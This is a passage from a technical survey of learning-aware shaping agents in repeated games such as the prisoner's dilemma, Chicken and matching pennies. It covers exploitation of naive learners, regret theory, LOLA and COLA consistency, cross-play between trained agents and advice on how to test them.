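|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 3.99 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 66% | 3.95 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| 25% | 33% | 3.98 | 0.07 | 0.0001 |

The starting policies varied less than their labels suggest. Even the least cooperative learner cooperated about a third of the time, and it cooperated 75% of the time after one of the outcomes in which only one player had cooperated. No learner in the experiment began close to full defection.

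The shaping agent's scores hardly differ, as in matching pennies (0.96 to 0.99) and Chicken (2.95 to 3.00). But each score comes from a separately trained agent with its own settings. The clipping range, which limits how far a PPO update can move the policy, varied by a factor of 2,000. These results therefore show that the training method is robust, but not that any one trained agent is.

The training results also give some reason to expect the agents to differ. The shaping agents reduced their own cooperation sooner and further when they trained against more cooperative learners. An agent trained against such learners might start exploiting a less cooperative one before teaching it to cooperate.

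The worked example shows how such a failure could go unnoticed. Suppose three shaping agents each play c = 1 for a fixed number of episodes and then switch to c = 0.51. Each agent's teaching period is just long enough to bring one kind of learner to full cooperation. With a learning rate of 0.1 and trials of 100 episodes, the agents average:

| Shaping agent | Learner starts at p = 0.75 | Learner starts at p = 0.5 | Learner starts at p = 0.25 |
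|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches for 3 episodes | −0.53 | −0.69 | −1.06 |
| Teaches for 5 episodes | −0.54 | −0.55 | −0.78 |
| Teaches for 8 episodes | −0.55 | −0.56 | −0.58 |

If a tester pairs each agent only with the learner it was designed for, the scores are −0.53, −0.55 and −0.58, so all three agents look equally robust. In the full table, however, the first agent loses about half a point per round against the least cooperative learner. The third agent does nearly as well as the others against the easier learners and much better against the hardest one.

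An agent with memory could avoid the problem by teaching until it observes full cooperation. This would also help when the agent doesn't know how fast the learner learns. If the learner starts at p = 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.02, the five-episode plan averages −1.10, while teaching until full cooperation averages −0.70.

A tester could cross-test the three ShapeLLM agents in the same way, using new copies of all three learners.

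### More than one learner

*Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) extended Shaper to groups of three, four and five players. In one set of experiments, a single shaping agent played with naive learners that it had not encountered in training. The learners all updated after each episode of 100 rounds, and a trial lasted 1,000 episodes. Unlike most naive learners in this literature, they kept their recurrent memory between episodes, so they may not count as naive under the stricter definition of Meulemans and colleagues.

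The experiments used four games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** a player gets 2 points for each co-player that cooperates, and 1 extra point for defecting.
- **Snowdrift:** one player is enough to clear the road for everyone, and the players who shovel share the cost.
- **Tragedy of the commons:** cooperation costs 3 points, and everyone gets 5 if enough players cooperate.
- **Stag hunt:** hunting costs 3 points, and everyone shares the catch if enough players hunt.

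With three players, the shaping agent exploited its co-players in all four games. With more players, its success varied, and it had particular difficulty in the stag hunt and the tragedy of the commons, which both require several cooperators. Souly and colleagues also compared the group's total payoff with that of a group of only naive learners. Shaper produced higher totals than LOLA in most games, but the advantage of both methods over naive learning shrank as the group grew. Each experiment used five random seeds, and the totals appear only in charts.

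The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma may be one reason. With a single learner, a shaping agent that returns cooperation gives the learner 2 points for each point it gave up. In a larger group, the agent makes only one move per round, and when it cooperates, every learner benefits. Suppose the agent cooperates only after rounds in which all the learners cooperated, and each learner cooperates with probability p regardless of past moves. One learner's cooperation then earns a reward only if all the other learners cooperated. Cooperating raises a learner's score only when p is above 0.5 in a group of three, 0.71 in a group of four and 0.79 in a group of five. Learners that start at p = 0.5 therefore have no incentive to cooperate more in any of these groups.

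If the agent can tell the learners apart, it can instead respond to only one of them. With c = 0.51, it can teach that learner to cooperate and gain 1.49 points per round over universal defection, whatever the size of the group. But the other learners keep defecting, so a group of three achieves about 50% of the possible gain from cooperation, a group of four 38% and a group of five 30%. A falling group result therefore doesn't prove that the agent has lost its influence, and testers should also report the agent's own gain and each learner's payoff.

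The games also change as players are added. The four-player tragedy of the commons requires at least three players to cooperate, which happens in 31% of rounds under random play. The five-player version also requires three, and random play achieves this in 50% of rounds. Souly and colleagues point out that the larger game is therefore easier in this respect. In the stag hunt, the incentive to cooperate varies irregularly with group size. Under the published payoff formula, the player who completes a successful hunt gains 1 point in a group of three, nothing in a group of four and 0.6 in a group of five. To isolate the effect of group size, a tester would have to adjust the payoffs to keep this incentive constant.

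### What regret says about classes of learners

Experiments can cover only a few update rules, but game theorists have proved results for whole classes of learners, which they define by regret. A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, with the other player's moves held fixed. A no-regret learner's average regret per round approaches zero as play continues. Like the naive update, regret doesn't account for how the other player would have reacted to different behaviour.

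Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how much a player who knows the learner's type can earn. They compare this with the Stackelberg value, V, which is the most a player can earn by publicly committing to a strategy to which the learner then plays its best reply. Their results depend on two further properties of the learner:

- A **mean-based** learner almost always plays the actions that would have earned the most so far. Multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm that favours actions with high past rewards, is one example.
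- A **no-swap-regret** learner passes a stricter test. For each action, the learner looks back at the rounds in which it played that action and asks whether some other action would have been better in those rounds. Its average gain from all such replacements must approach zero.

The main results, for games in which none of the learner's actions is redundant, are:

| Learner | What the other player can average per round in the long run |
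|---|---|
| Any no-regret learner | At least V, or as close to it as the player likes |
| No-regret learner in a constant-sum game | No more than V |
| No-regret learner with two actions | No more than V |
| No-swap-regret learner | No more than V |
| Mean-based learner with three or more actions | More than V in some games |

The first result holds because the player can commit to a strategy that is close to the Stackelberg strategy and makes the desired reply strictly best. Every other reply then earns the learner less, so a no-regret learner can choose those replies only in a vanishing share of rounds. For the no-swap-regret result, Deng and colleagues group the rounds by the learner's action. Within each group, that action must be close to a best reply to the mix of moves the learner faced, so the player can't average more than V in any group.

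A small game shows how a mean-based learner can do worse. The shaping player chooses X or Y, the learner chooses L, M or R, and each cell gives the shaping player's payoff first:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 0, 0.1 | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| **Y** | 0, −1 | −1, 1 | 1, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The shaping player wants the outcome (Y, R), but if it plays Y more than half the time, M becomes a better reply than R. Against a learner that always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far, the shaping player can average 0.45 per round by playing X for 500 rounds and then Y for 500. The learner plays L during the first half, while L's total rises to 50 and M's falls to −500. L loses its lead after 50 rounds of the second half. The learner then plays R for the remaining 450 rounds, because M needs the whole second half to make up its losses.

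The learner's total is 0, and no single action would have earned more, so it has no regret. Its swap regret is large, however, because it would have earned 450 points by playing M in the 450 rounds in which it played R. The low regret does not show that the shaping player first made M's record worse and then benefited from the learner's reliance on that record.

In the prisoner's dilemma, none of this works if the learner chooses its move separately in each round. On the scale where mutual defection gives each player −2, defecting always earns 1 point more than cooperating, so every cooperative move adds a point of regret relative to constant defection. A no-regret learner must stop cooperating almost entirely, and the other player's long-run average can't exceed −2. The other player can't do better by committing to a strategy either, because the learner's best reply to any strategy is to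 defect.

Extortion is possible only because a naive learner maximises its return over a whole episode, in which the co-player reacts to the learner's moves. To apply the theory, we have to treat each episode as a round and each policy for the episode as an action. A player can make full cooperation the learner's best reply by committing to reciprocate slightly more than half of the learner's cooperation. The Stackelberg value of this larger game is therefore −0.5, which matches the payoff limit derived earlier from the learner's security level.

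A shaping agent also can't push a no-regret learner beyond that limit for long. Constant defection earns at least −2 in every episode, so a no-regret learner must average at least −2 in the long run, and the shaping agent can then average at most −0.5. Shaper's co-player in the matrix prisoner's dilemma averaged −2.8, so its regret was at least 0.8 per round over the rounds that score covers. The result is therefore little evidence of how Shaper would do against no-regret learners.

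A learner's regret depends partly on its learning rate. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) cites a classical regret bound of the form 1/η + ηT for one common family of algorithms, where η is a constant learning rate and T is the number of rounds. The second term grows in proportion to T, so average regret is not guaranteed to vanish unless the learner lowers the rate over time or sets it low enough for the length of play.

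In matching pennies, a shaping agent can exploit a learner whose learning rate η is constant. Suppose the learner shows heads with probability 0.5, and the agent wins when the coins match. The agent shows heads for one episode and earns nothing on average, but the learner's probability of heads falls by 2η. The agent then shows tails for an episode, which earns it 4η per round and moves the learner back to 0.5. By alternating, the agent averages 2η per round, or 0.1 at η = 0.05, without observing the learner.

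Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that alternating play can still earn a surplus when the learner's record of past payoffs is noisy and its learning rate falls, provided the learner remains responsive enough. The guaranteed total grows with the sum of the learning rates. If the rate in round t is proportional to 1/√t, the sum over T rounds grows like √T, so the average gain per round halves when play lasts four times as long. If a shaping agent's average score in matching pennies falls this way in longer trials, its advantage probably comes from the learner's changes in strategy. If the score stays high against a learner that should have low regret, the tester should check the learner's implementation.

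### When naive learners cooperate by themselves

The usual baseline for a shaping agent in the prisoner's dilemma is two naive learners defecting against each other. In larger populations, this baseline can change even though every learner is still selfish.

In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated 2,500 learners that all played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with each other in pairs. Each learner cooperated with one probability if its co-player had just cooperated (reciprocity) and another if its co-player had just defected (forgiveness). After each set of games, every learner took a gradient step towards a higher average payoff against the whole population.

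When all learners had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended up defecting unconditionally. When the experimenters drew the rates at random between 0.01 and 0.39, keeping the average at 0.2, the population settled on generous tit-for-tat, in which a player almost always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. Average payoffs were then close to those of full cooperation.

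The incentive behind this is the same as in the worked example. If cooperating lowers the player's payoff by c and raises the co-player's by b, cooperating more benefits the player only against a co-player whose reciprocity exceeds its forgiveness by more than c/b. Wolfe and Plotkin set c/b to 0.5 in their main simulations, the same threshold as in the worked example.

At the start, few players are reciprocal enough, so everyone becomes less forgiving. Fast learners also lose their reciprocity and soon defect unconditionally. Slow learners change later, when most of the others already defect. By then they rarely meet a player that has just cooperated, so reciprocity hardly affects their payoff and the gradient leaves their reciprocity almost unchanged. Once all players have become unforgiving, these slow learners still reward cooperation, and the others gradually learn to cooperate with them.

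To check this explanation, the experimenters changed the learning rates at the point where forgiveness had collapsed. The population that had learned at varied rates still came to cooperate when all its members received the same low rate. The population that had learned at a uniform rate still ended up defecting when its members received varied rates. The mix of strategies at that point therefore determined the outcome.

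Cooperation was more common when its benefits were large relative to its cost. Runs with the same settings often had different outcomes in populations of 10, but were almost identical in populations of 1,000. Small random errors in the updates also led a large population with uniform rates to something like generous tit-for-tat, but an isolated pair of noisy learners still ended in mutual defection.

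The standard two-player baseline is therefore not in doubt, but a tester who uses a population has to measure a baseline for that population, keeping the same size and mix of learning rates and replacing the shaping agent with another naive learner. A second control should replace the shaping agent with a fixed tit-for-tat player. Slow learners promote cooperation in these simulations because they keep reciprocating, and any player that never stops reciprocating might have the same effect. The tester should credit the shaping agent only with what it achieves beyond these controls.

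These simulations do not explain the results of Souly and colleagues, whose learners played one joint game instead of many separate pairs.

### A grid of learners

The grid below varies five properties of the learner. The middle column shows an example training set-up, which the tester should replace with the agent's own.

| Property | In training | Other settings to test |
|---|---|---|
| Update algorithm | PPO | Exact gradient; A2C; multiplicative weights; a no-swap-regret algorithm |
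| Learning rate | The usual rate | A tenth of it; ten times as high; falling over time; zero after two episodes |
| Memory | Last pair of moves | None; the whole current episode |
| Starting policy | Cooperates about half the time | Cooperates in 5% of rounds; cooperates in 95%; tit-for-tat |
| Group size | One learner | Two learners; four with equal rates; four with varied rates |

Multiplicative weights and no-swap-regret algorithms need a short list of actions. Before each episode, the tester can have them choose from a few complete policies, such as constant defection, constant cooperation and tit-for-tat.

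Testing all 1,200 combinations with 20 learners each would take 24,000 trials. Changing one property at a time requires only 17 combinations, including the training set-up, or 340 trials. This misses properties that are difficult only in combination, such as slow learning and a start near full defection, so the tester should add a few dozen combinations chosen at random.

The shaping agent must stay the same across cells, with no further training or tuning. Group size may be an exception, because an agent built to observe one co-player often can't accept the moves of four as input. If the tester has to train a new agent for larger groups, those results describe the training method and belong in a separate table.

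For each cell, the report should give both sides' average payoffs, the baseline without a shaping agent and, because an average can hide large differences, the score against the worst single learner. In the matrix prisoner's dilemma, Khan and colleagues report a mean of −0.6 for M-FOS over 20 learners, with a standard deviation of 0.14. If the scores are normally distributed, the worst of the 20 would be about −0.86. The tester should also compute each learner's regret from the trial record, using the definition in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) or a similar one, to show whether a high score came from a learner that was failing by its own standard.

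The lowest cell average will usually be slightly below that cell's true value, because the tester picks the cell after seeing the results. With 17 equally difficult cells and the spread just mentioned, the lowest average would fall about 0.06 below the true value by chance. The tester should therefore rerun the worst cell with new learners and report the second result.

A low score may also mean that the learner is hard for any agent to shape, like the slow-moving learners near full defection described earlier. To check this, the tester can train a specialist agent for each of the worst few cells and report how much lower the general agent scores. In the worked example, the agent that teaches for three episodes scores −1.06 against the least cooperative learner, while the specialist scores −0.58. Most of the gap between −1.06 and the three-episode agent's best score of −0.53 therefore comes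 from its failure to adapt, and only 0.05 comes from the learner being more difficult.

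## Testing shaping agents against each other

The naive learners described so far do not try to influence the shaping agent, but another shaping agent does. A good score against naive learners is therefore weak evidence of how two shaping agents will play against each other.

### What LOLA assumes about its co-player

LOLA illustrates the problem well because its assumption about the co-player is part of its formula. A naive learner raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its own return given both players' current parameters. Foerster and colleagues replaced this with

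V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × gradient of V₂ with respect to θ₂

This is the return the agent would get after the co-player had taken one naive step with learning rate η. The size and direction of that step depend on θ₁, because the agent's play determines what is profitable for the co-player. LOLA therefore differentiates through the step. If each player has a single parameter and the steps are small, the update is

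δ × [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂]

where δ is the agent's own learning rate. The first term in the brackets is the naive gradient. The second is the shaping term, which multiplies the agent's gain from a change in the co-player's parameter by the agent's influence on that change.

In the worked example, the agent returns cooperation with probability c and earns −2 + (2 − c)p, while the learner cooperates with probability p and earns −2 + (2c − 1)p. The naive gradient for c is −p, so a naive agent always becomes less generous. LOLA adds a shaping term of 2η(2 − c). When p and c are both 0.5, the two terms sum to −0.5 + 3η, so a LOLA agent becomes more generous only if η is above about 0.17. Below that, it reduces c, as a naive agent would.

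Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) found in *COLA* that LOLA and several related methods all ended in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma when the assumed learning rate η, also called the look-ahead rate, was 0.03. Their rates apply to log-odds and are not comparable with the 0.17 above, but the example suggests why a low rate leads to defection.

LOLA assumes that its opponent takes a plain gradient step with learning rate η. This is correct for a naive learner that uses that rate, but not for a second LOLA agent, whose step also includes a shaping term.

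The error is easy to calculate in the Tandem game, which Willi and colleagues use for their analysis. The players choose numbers x and y. The first tries to minimise (x + y)² − 2x and the second (x + y)² − 2y, so each benefits from raising its own number, but a high sum hurts both. Naive learners with a learning rate of 0.1 settle where x + y = 1. If they start from equal numbers, each ends with a loss of 0.

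Suppose two LOLA agents start at that point, with x and y both at 0.5. Each predicts that the other will stay where it is, because the naive gradient there is zero. Each also calculates that for every point it adds to its own number, the other will lower its number by 0.2. Each therefore underestimates the loss from raising its number, and both raise theirs by 0.04. They eventually settle at x + y = 1.31, with a loss of 0.41 each. Willi and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped.

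### Higher-order LOLA and consistency

One possible fix is to assume a more sophisticated co-player. Naive learning is order zero and ordinary LOLA is first order. Second-order LOLA assumes that the co-player uses ordinary LOLA, third-order LOLA assumes that the co-player uses second-order LOLA, and so on.

Foerster and colleagues found that an agent gained nothing in the prisoner's dilemma by using higher-order terms against LOLA, and suggested that LOLA might be a stable choice for both players among gradient-based rules. Lu and colleagues later trained M-FOS, which doesn't rely on such rules, against LOLA. The version trained with a genetic algorithm averaged −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, while the version trained with PPO averaged −1.03 to LOLA's −1.02. LOLA can therefore be exploited, but not every training method produces an agent that does so.

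If the updates approach a limit as the order rises, two agents that both use the limiting update can predict each other correctly. Willi and colleagues define this property, consistency, for any pair of update functions f₁ and f₂. Written for returns instead of losses, their condition is that for all parameter values

f₁(θ₁, θ₂) = α × gradient with respect to θ₁ of V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂(θ₁, θ₂))

and that the same holds with the players' roles exchanged. Each player's step must be the one it would choose if it knew the other's update function. Willi and colleagues proved that the limiting update is consistent, provided that the updates and certain of their derivatives converge.

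LOLA updates do not always converge as their order increases. In the Tandem game with a rate of 1, starting from x + y = 1, the steps for orders zero to three are 0, 4, 12 and 28. COLA (consistent LOLA) avoids this sequence by training two neural networks to output updates that satisfy both consistency equations as closely as possible.

Consistent updates work at a wider range of learning rates. In a game where one player's loss is xy and the other's is −xy, LOLA diverges at every rate above 1. Every linear consistent update converges at any rate, and faster at higher rates. In matching pennies with a rate of 10, COLA converged while LOLA mostly did not. In the prisoner's dilemma with a rate of 1, COLA learned a noisy version of tit-for-tat that earned close to the best possible joint payoff.

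COLA's networks satisfy the equations only approximately. In the prisoner's dilemma, they were more consistent than LOLA only at high rates. At a rate of 1, COLA's consistency error was 1.06, compared with 381 for fourth-order LOLA. At a rate of 0.03, COLA's error was 0.16, much larger than the 0.002 of ordinary LOLA.

Consistency does not fix LOLA's failure to preserve stable fixed points. A stable fixed point is the multi-learner counterpart of a local minimum: naive learners that reach it stay there, and small disturbances don't drive them away. The points where x + y = 1 in the Tandem game are examples, and two LOLA agents leave them. Letcher suggested in his 2018 master's thesis that LOLA's inconsistency might be the cause. COLA, which he co-wrote, later showed that it is not, at least for linear updates in the Tandem game, where no consistent update of that kind preserves more than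 one of these points.

In the example above, consistency cuts the loss to about half that of two LOLA agents. At a rate of 0.1, the higher-order updates converge, and two agents that use the limit settle at x + y = 1.17 with a loss of 0.20 each. Wrong predictions therefore cause roughly half of the LOLA agents' loss. The rest remains even when each agent predicts the other perfectly, because each still tries to push the other's number down.

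### Frozen agents in cross-play

A tester can freeze two trained shaping agents before matching them, which shows how their existing policies work together, or let them keep training with each other, which shows where their learning leads. LOLA learns during every match, so it can be tested only in the second way.

Khan and colleagues ran the first kind of test in the gridworld prisoner's dilemma with agents that had trained only on naive learners. Neither agent updated its parameters, but Shaper and M-FOS could still use their memories to adapt their play during the trial. Each row below gives the named agent's score per episode, averaged over five seeds.

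| Agent | With Shaper | With the Good Shepherd | With M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 16.48 | 28.61 | 7.32 |
| The Good Shepherd | 20.23 | 0 | 1.91 |
| M-FOS | 5.08 | 1.35 | 16.25 |

Against naive learners, Shaper scored highest (22.44), followed by the Good Shepherd (16.16) and M-FOS (15.49). Shaper also has the highest average over the three partners in this test, 17.47, while the other two average about 7.5 each. But the order depends heavily on the partner. When the partner is M-FOS, another M-FOS agent earns more than twice as much as Shaper does. The Good Shepherd, which came second against naive learners, earns nothing when paired with another Good Shepherd.

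Khan and colleagues conclude that Shaper's policies are more robust outside their training conditions and improve joint welfare in cross-play. The results with the Good Shepherd support this, since it and Shaper earn 48.84 in total, more than Shaper and a naive learner earned together. Shaper and M-FOS do much worse, earning 12.40 in total. That is barely more than the 11.12 of two naive learners, although two Shapers or two M-FOS agents earn more than 32. M-FOS and the Good Shepherd earn even less together, with a total of 3.26.

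Two Good Shepherds probably never completed an interaction, since they scored exactly 0 on every seed. An interaction requires both players to hold coins and one of them to fire its beam, so two agents that had each learned to rely on a partner for one of these steps could wait indefinitely. Recording the number of interactions would show whether a low score comes from defection or from a failure to interact.

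Freezing the agents also removes the learning they trained to influence. Their naive co-players updated after every episode, whereas a frozen Good Shepherd never changes. The table therefore measures how well the agents' learned policies perform against each other, which matters if developers deploy agents with fixed parameters. It doesn't show whether one agent could shape another that was still learning.

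### Agents that go on training together

Extortionists can get opposite results on the two tests. Suppose two frozen players both use a zero-determinant strategy with an extortion factor of 3. Each player's strategy forces its own gain above the mutual-defection payoff to be three times the other's. Both conditions can hold only if both gains are zero, so the pair ends in mutual defection.

Meulemans and colleagues trained shaping agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using exact gradients and policies consisting of five probabilities. Agents trained against naive learners became extortionists, even when they started from pure defection. Zero-determinant strategies fitted the learned policies well but random policies badly. When two of these extortionists continued training against each other, they became cooperative.

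The paper's appendix explains that each agent plays the same policy in every episode, so when two learning-aware agents meet, the experimenters update each with the ordinary naive gradient. In this phase, each agent is a naive learner that starts with an extortionate policy. Cooperation is the best reply to extortion, so each agent's policy moves the other towards cooperating. The result does not show that either agent foresees the other's attempts to shape it.

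Learning-aware agents came to cooperate with each other in groups that included naive learners, but not in groups without them. In a group of learning-aware agents that all defect, an agent gets no evidence from experience that rewarding cooperation would benefit it. When the group includes naive learners, the gradient changes to favour sometimes cooperating after a round in which the agent defected and its co-player cooperated, because this teaches the learner to cooperate more.

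The experimenters confirmed this by starting agents with about a 1% chance of cooperating in every situation. The agents first learned to shape naive learners, and somewhat later the learning-aware agents began to cooperate with each other. Agents that started with tit-for-tat moved away from it in mixed groups because a slightly different policy shapes naive learners faster, but they still cooperated fully with each other.

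Recurrent networks trained on sampled games gave similar results. In each match, an agent had a 75% chance of meeting a naive learner and otherwise met one of three other learning-aware agents. It was not told which kind it faced. Agents trained with COALA-PG exploited naive learners and cooperated with each other, while agents with the same network trained with the M-FOS rule defected against each other.

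The outcome also depended on which method the partner used. In a pool of naive learners, one COALA-PG agent and one M-FOS agent, the two learning-aware agents averaged 0.850 and 0.853 against each other. Full cooperation is worth 1, so both must have cooperated in about 85% of rounds. A developer who tested the M-FOS rule only against copies of itself would have concluded that it leads to defection.

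Meulemans and colleagues did not train COALA-PG against LOLA because they considered the match unfair. A LOLA agent would do all its learning within a single COALA-PG trial. The COALA-PG agent would then meet many new LOLA agents and learn how they develop, but no LOLA agent would ever observe the COALA-PG agent's updates. The researchers expect that COALA-PG would extort LOLA much as it extorts naive learners. Reports on matches between learning agents should therefore state how often each agent updates and which agents restart between trials.

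### Cooperation in CleanUp-lite

Meulemans and colleagues repeated the mixed-group experiment in CleanUp-lite, where cooperation requires a sequence of actions. The grid has five rows and four columns, with an orchard on the left and a river on the right. Apples stop growing once three river squares are dirty. A player has to cross the grid to clean the river, while its co-player can stay in the orchard and eat.

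COALA-PG agents trained in a mixed pool earned more when playing each other than agents trained with the other methods did. They also divided the cleaning more evenly and zapped each other less often. The river was cleaner, and more apples grew. The researchers ran five seeds and reported the results in charts.

They also report less zapping between these agents than between a COALA-PG agent and a naive learner in the experiment without other learning-aware agents, and take this as a sign that the agents shape each other. That comparison is weak because the two experiments also differed in trial length and in how the naive learners started, as described earlier. The shaping agents in the mixed pool also trained with a different algorithm and for ten times as many iterations. The comparison between methods is more reliable because all the agents in it trained in the same kind of pool.

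### Looking further ahead can make agents worse partners

LOLA agents can cooperate with each other without any naive learners in the group. To find out why, Meulemans and colleagues trained pairs of LOLA agents in the prisoner's dilemma, varying whether each agent assumes its co-player will take 1, 2, 3, 10 or 20 naive steps. They used exact gradients and 64 seeds.

Agents with few look-ahead steps learned to cooperate, but those with many steps earned low rewards together. To check whether looking far ahead had broken the algorithm and produced agents that always defect, the experimenters froze a policy from the end of training with 20 steps and trained a new, randomly initialised naive learner against it. The learner came to cooperate on unfair terms. The agents had learned to extort, and their rewards with each other were low because each was trying to extort the other.

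This happens because a LOLA agent calculates its update against a simulated co-player, which starts with the real player's parameters and takes a number of naive learning steps. After one or two steps, the simulated player still resembles the real one. If the real one is an extortionist, the agent's gradient reflects how poorly the agent does against an extortionist, which pushes it towards cooperation. After 20 steps, the simulated player has become what a naive learner would become, and the agent optimises its policy to exploit a player that the real co-player never turns into.

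The researchers tested this explanation by adding the ordinary gradient, calculated against the co-player's current policy, to the updates of agents with three or more look-ahead steps. They gave this gradient a weight of 25% for agents with three steps, rising to 60% for agents with 20. The agents then earned higher rewards with each other. The long look-ahead had lacked information about the co-player's current policy.

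An agent that looks further ahead is a better shaper in one sense, because it accounts for more of a naive learner's future. In this experiment, however, agents that looked further ahead did worse when paired with each other. A developer who selected agents by how well they extort naive learners could therefore end up with agents that do badly together.

The experiment doesn't fully establish such a reversal in rank, because it reports a match with a new naive learner only for the agents with 20 look-ahead steps. Running the same match for all five settings would fill this gap. What counts as few or many steps also depends on the assumed learning rate, which was 10 for one look-ahead step and 5 for the other settings, so each simulated step was large.

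Lu and colleagues give a more direct example with the average payoffs below from Chicken, where each player loses 100 in a crash. M-MAML learns only a starting policy and then updates like a naive learner.

| Method | Against a naive learner | Against its own kind |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| LOLA | 0.94 | −85.96 |
| M-MAML | 0.27 | −0.15 |
| Naive learning | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Against naive learners, LOLA is almost as good as M-FOS and far ahead of M-MAML. Against itself, it is by far the worst of the four, with crashes in about 86% of rounds. After a single update, a LOLA agent usually drives straight because it predicts that its co-player will learn to swerve. A naive learner does learn to swerve, but two LOLA agents usually both drive straight and crash.

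Whether LOLA agents crash in Chicken may depend on how the update is computed. Willi and colleagues found that LOLA crashed when they used the small-step approximation, but swerved at high look-ahead rates when they directly differentiated the return after the co-player's step. Lu and colleagues define LOLA in the direct form and still report crashes, so that form alone doesn't prevent them. The two groups may have used different settings.

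When two shaping agents play each other, the result can also depend on which one commits first. When M-FOS had to start from a random policy, it averaged −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87, because LOLA was already driving straight after its first update. When M-FOS could choose its starting policy, it averaged 0.5 to LOLA's −1.5. A tester should therefore give both agents the same control over their first episode, or run the match both ways.

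### From naive partners to self-play

M-FOS learns from experience over a whole trial and has no built-in model of its co-player, so two M-FOS agents do not wrongly model each other as naive learners, as two LOLA agents do. But training them only with each other is unstable, for reasons given in an earlier section.

Lu and colleagues solved this with a schedule for λ, the probability that an M-FOS agent's next partner is a naive learner instead of another M-FOS agent. λ starts at 1 and falls to 0 slowly enough for the agents to stay close to the best policy for the current mix of partners. The idea comes partly from the tracing procedure in game theory, which selects among equilibria by starting all players from a shared expectation of how the others will behave and letting them adjust. In this schedule, the agents all start from a good reply to a naive learner.

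At the end of the schedule, two M-FOS agents averaged −1.01 in the prisoner's dilemma, which is almost full cooperation, and their policies were close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, two M-FOS agents earned 20.56 each. When an M-FOS agent played a PPO learner, it earned 44.26 but the learner lost 24.62, so their combined score was about half that of two M-FOS agents.

The findings of Meulemans and colleagues explain why the schedule can work. While λ is high, the agents learn to extort, which takes them out of mutual defection. As λ falls, they increasingly meet other extortionists and learn to cooperate. Cooperation did not collapse once λ reached 0, so the agents did not need naive partners throughout. In this schedule, naive partners seem to serve mainly to get the agents out of defection.

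Meulemans and colleagues found that the same M-FOS training rule led to defection in their sampled games, even with naive learners in the pool. They point out that Lu and colleagues had used exact returns and small tables of probabilities. A good schedule doesn't help if the training rule gives too little weight to how an agent's actions affect later episodes.

An agent that has finished the schedule no longer plays against naive learners, and it may also have changed how it treats them. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS separately for each type of opponent, so the agent that scored −1.01 is not the one that exploited naive learners. To claim that a single agent can do both, a developer has to retest it against naive learners after self-play.

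### Agents that adapt within an episode

Weis and colleagues obtained cooperation without using any co-players from the usual naive-learner setup. Their agents played half of their games against other learning agents and half against fixed strategies with randomly chosen probabilities. In each 100-round game, the agents remembered everything that had happened so far but were not told what kind of co-player they faced.

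The researchers trained agents with two methods, A2C and one they call predictive policy improvement. In the second, a network learns to predict the course of a game, including both players' moves and the rewards. The agent simulates continuations with this network, shifts its choices towards moves with higher predicted rewards, and then retrains the network on the games it has played. Agents trained with either method came to cooperate with each other.

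Weis and colleagues then separated the process into stages. An agent trained only against random fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent's strategy and switch to the best reply within a game. They then trained new agents against a frozen copy of this agent, and the new agents learned to extort it. When two of these extortionists trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation within a game. Their parameter updates then reinforced this, and both became cooperative across games as well.

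Two changes to training led to defection instead. In one, the agents trained only with another learning agent, with no varied strategies to adapt to. In the other, the pool stayed mixed, but the agents received a label for learning co-players and the exact probabilities of fixed ones. The researchers conclude that having to infer the co-player's strategy is essential to cooperation. The label also divides training into two problems, because an agent can learn to defect against labelled learners without losing anything against fixed strategies. Without the label, the agent's habit of adapting to fixed strategies carries over to its games with learners, who can then influence it.

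These agents are hard to classify as naive or learning-aware. Those trained with A2C update their parameters to raise their own return and treat other agents as part of the environment, which makes them naive by the definition used so far. They also meet the stricter condition set by Meulemans and colleagues, because they see only the current episode. Yet they learn to shape their co-players. Weis and colleagues describe them as naive on the fast timescale of a single game and learning-aware on the slow timescale of parameter updates.

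The apparent contradiction arises because only some co-players learn within an episode. A naive update accounts for the co-player's reactions within an episode, so it can reward the agent for influencing a co-player that learns during that time. The same update rule therefore produces an agent that can shape some co-players but not others.

A test report is more informative if it states what each player can change within an episode, what it changes between episodes, and the period over which it sums its reward. A tester who uses a large sequence model as the naive learner should also check whether the model adapts during play. One way is to freeze its parameters, play a long episode, and compare its probability of cooperating after the same pair of moves early and late in the episode. If the probability changes systematically, the model's behaviour depends on more than the last moves, and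 the shaping agent may be steering this adaptation within the episode as well as the model's parameter updates.

### Naive learners as training partners

A naive learner is easy to exploit, which makes it a weak test opponent, but it can be a useful training partner. It responds to rewards quickly and predictably, so an agent that trains with it can discover that its own behaviour changes what others do later. Both the mixed groups and the M-FOS schedule rely on this.

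Training only on naive learners, however, rewards extortion and never exposes the agent to a co-player that also extorts. Khan and colleagues trained their agents this way, and the agents' scores with each other ranged from 0 to 28.61. According to Meulemans and colleagues, naive partners push an agent towards extortion while learning-aware partners push it towards cooperation, so robust cooperation requires a balance between the two.

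Other partners can also serve this purpose. In experiments by Weis and colleagues, agents became adaptive by playing against random fixed strategies, and could then shape each other's behavior. LOLA agents with few look-ahead steps cooperate after encountering only simulated naive learners. All of these agents seem to need experience, real or simulated, with a co-player that responds to how they treat it. Naive learners are a simple way to provide this, particularly when the agents themselves don't adapt within an episode.

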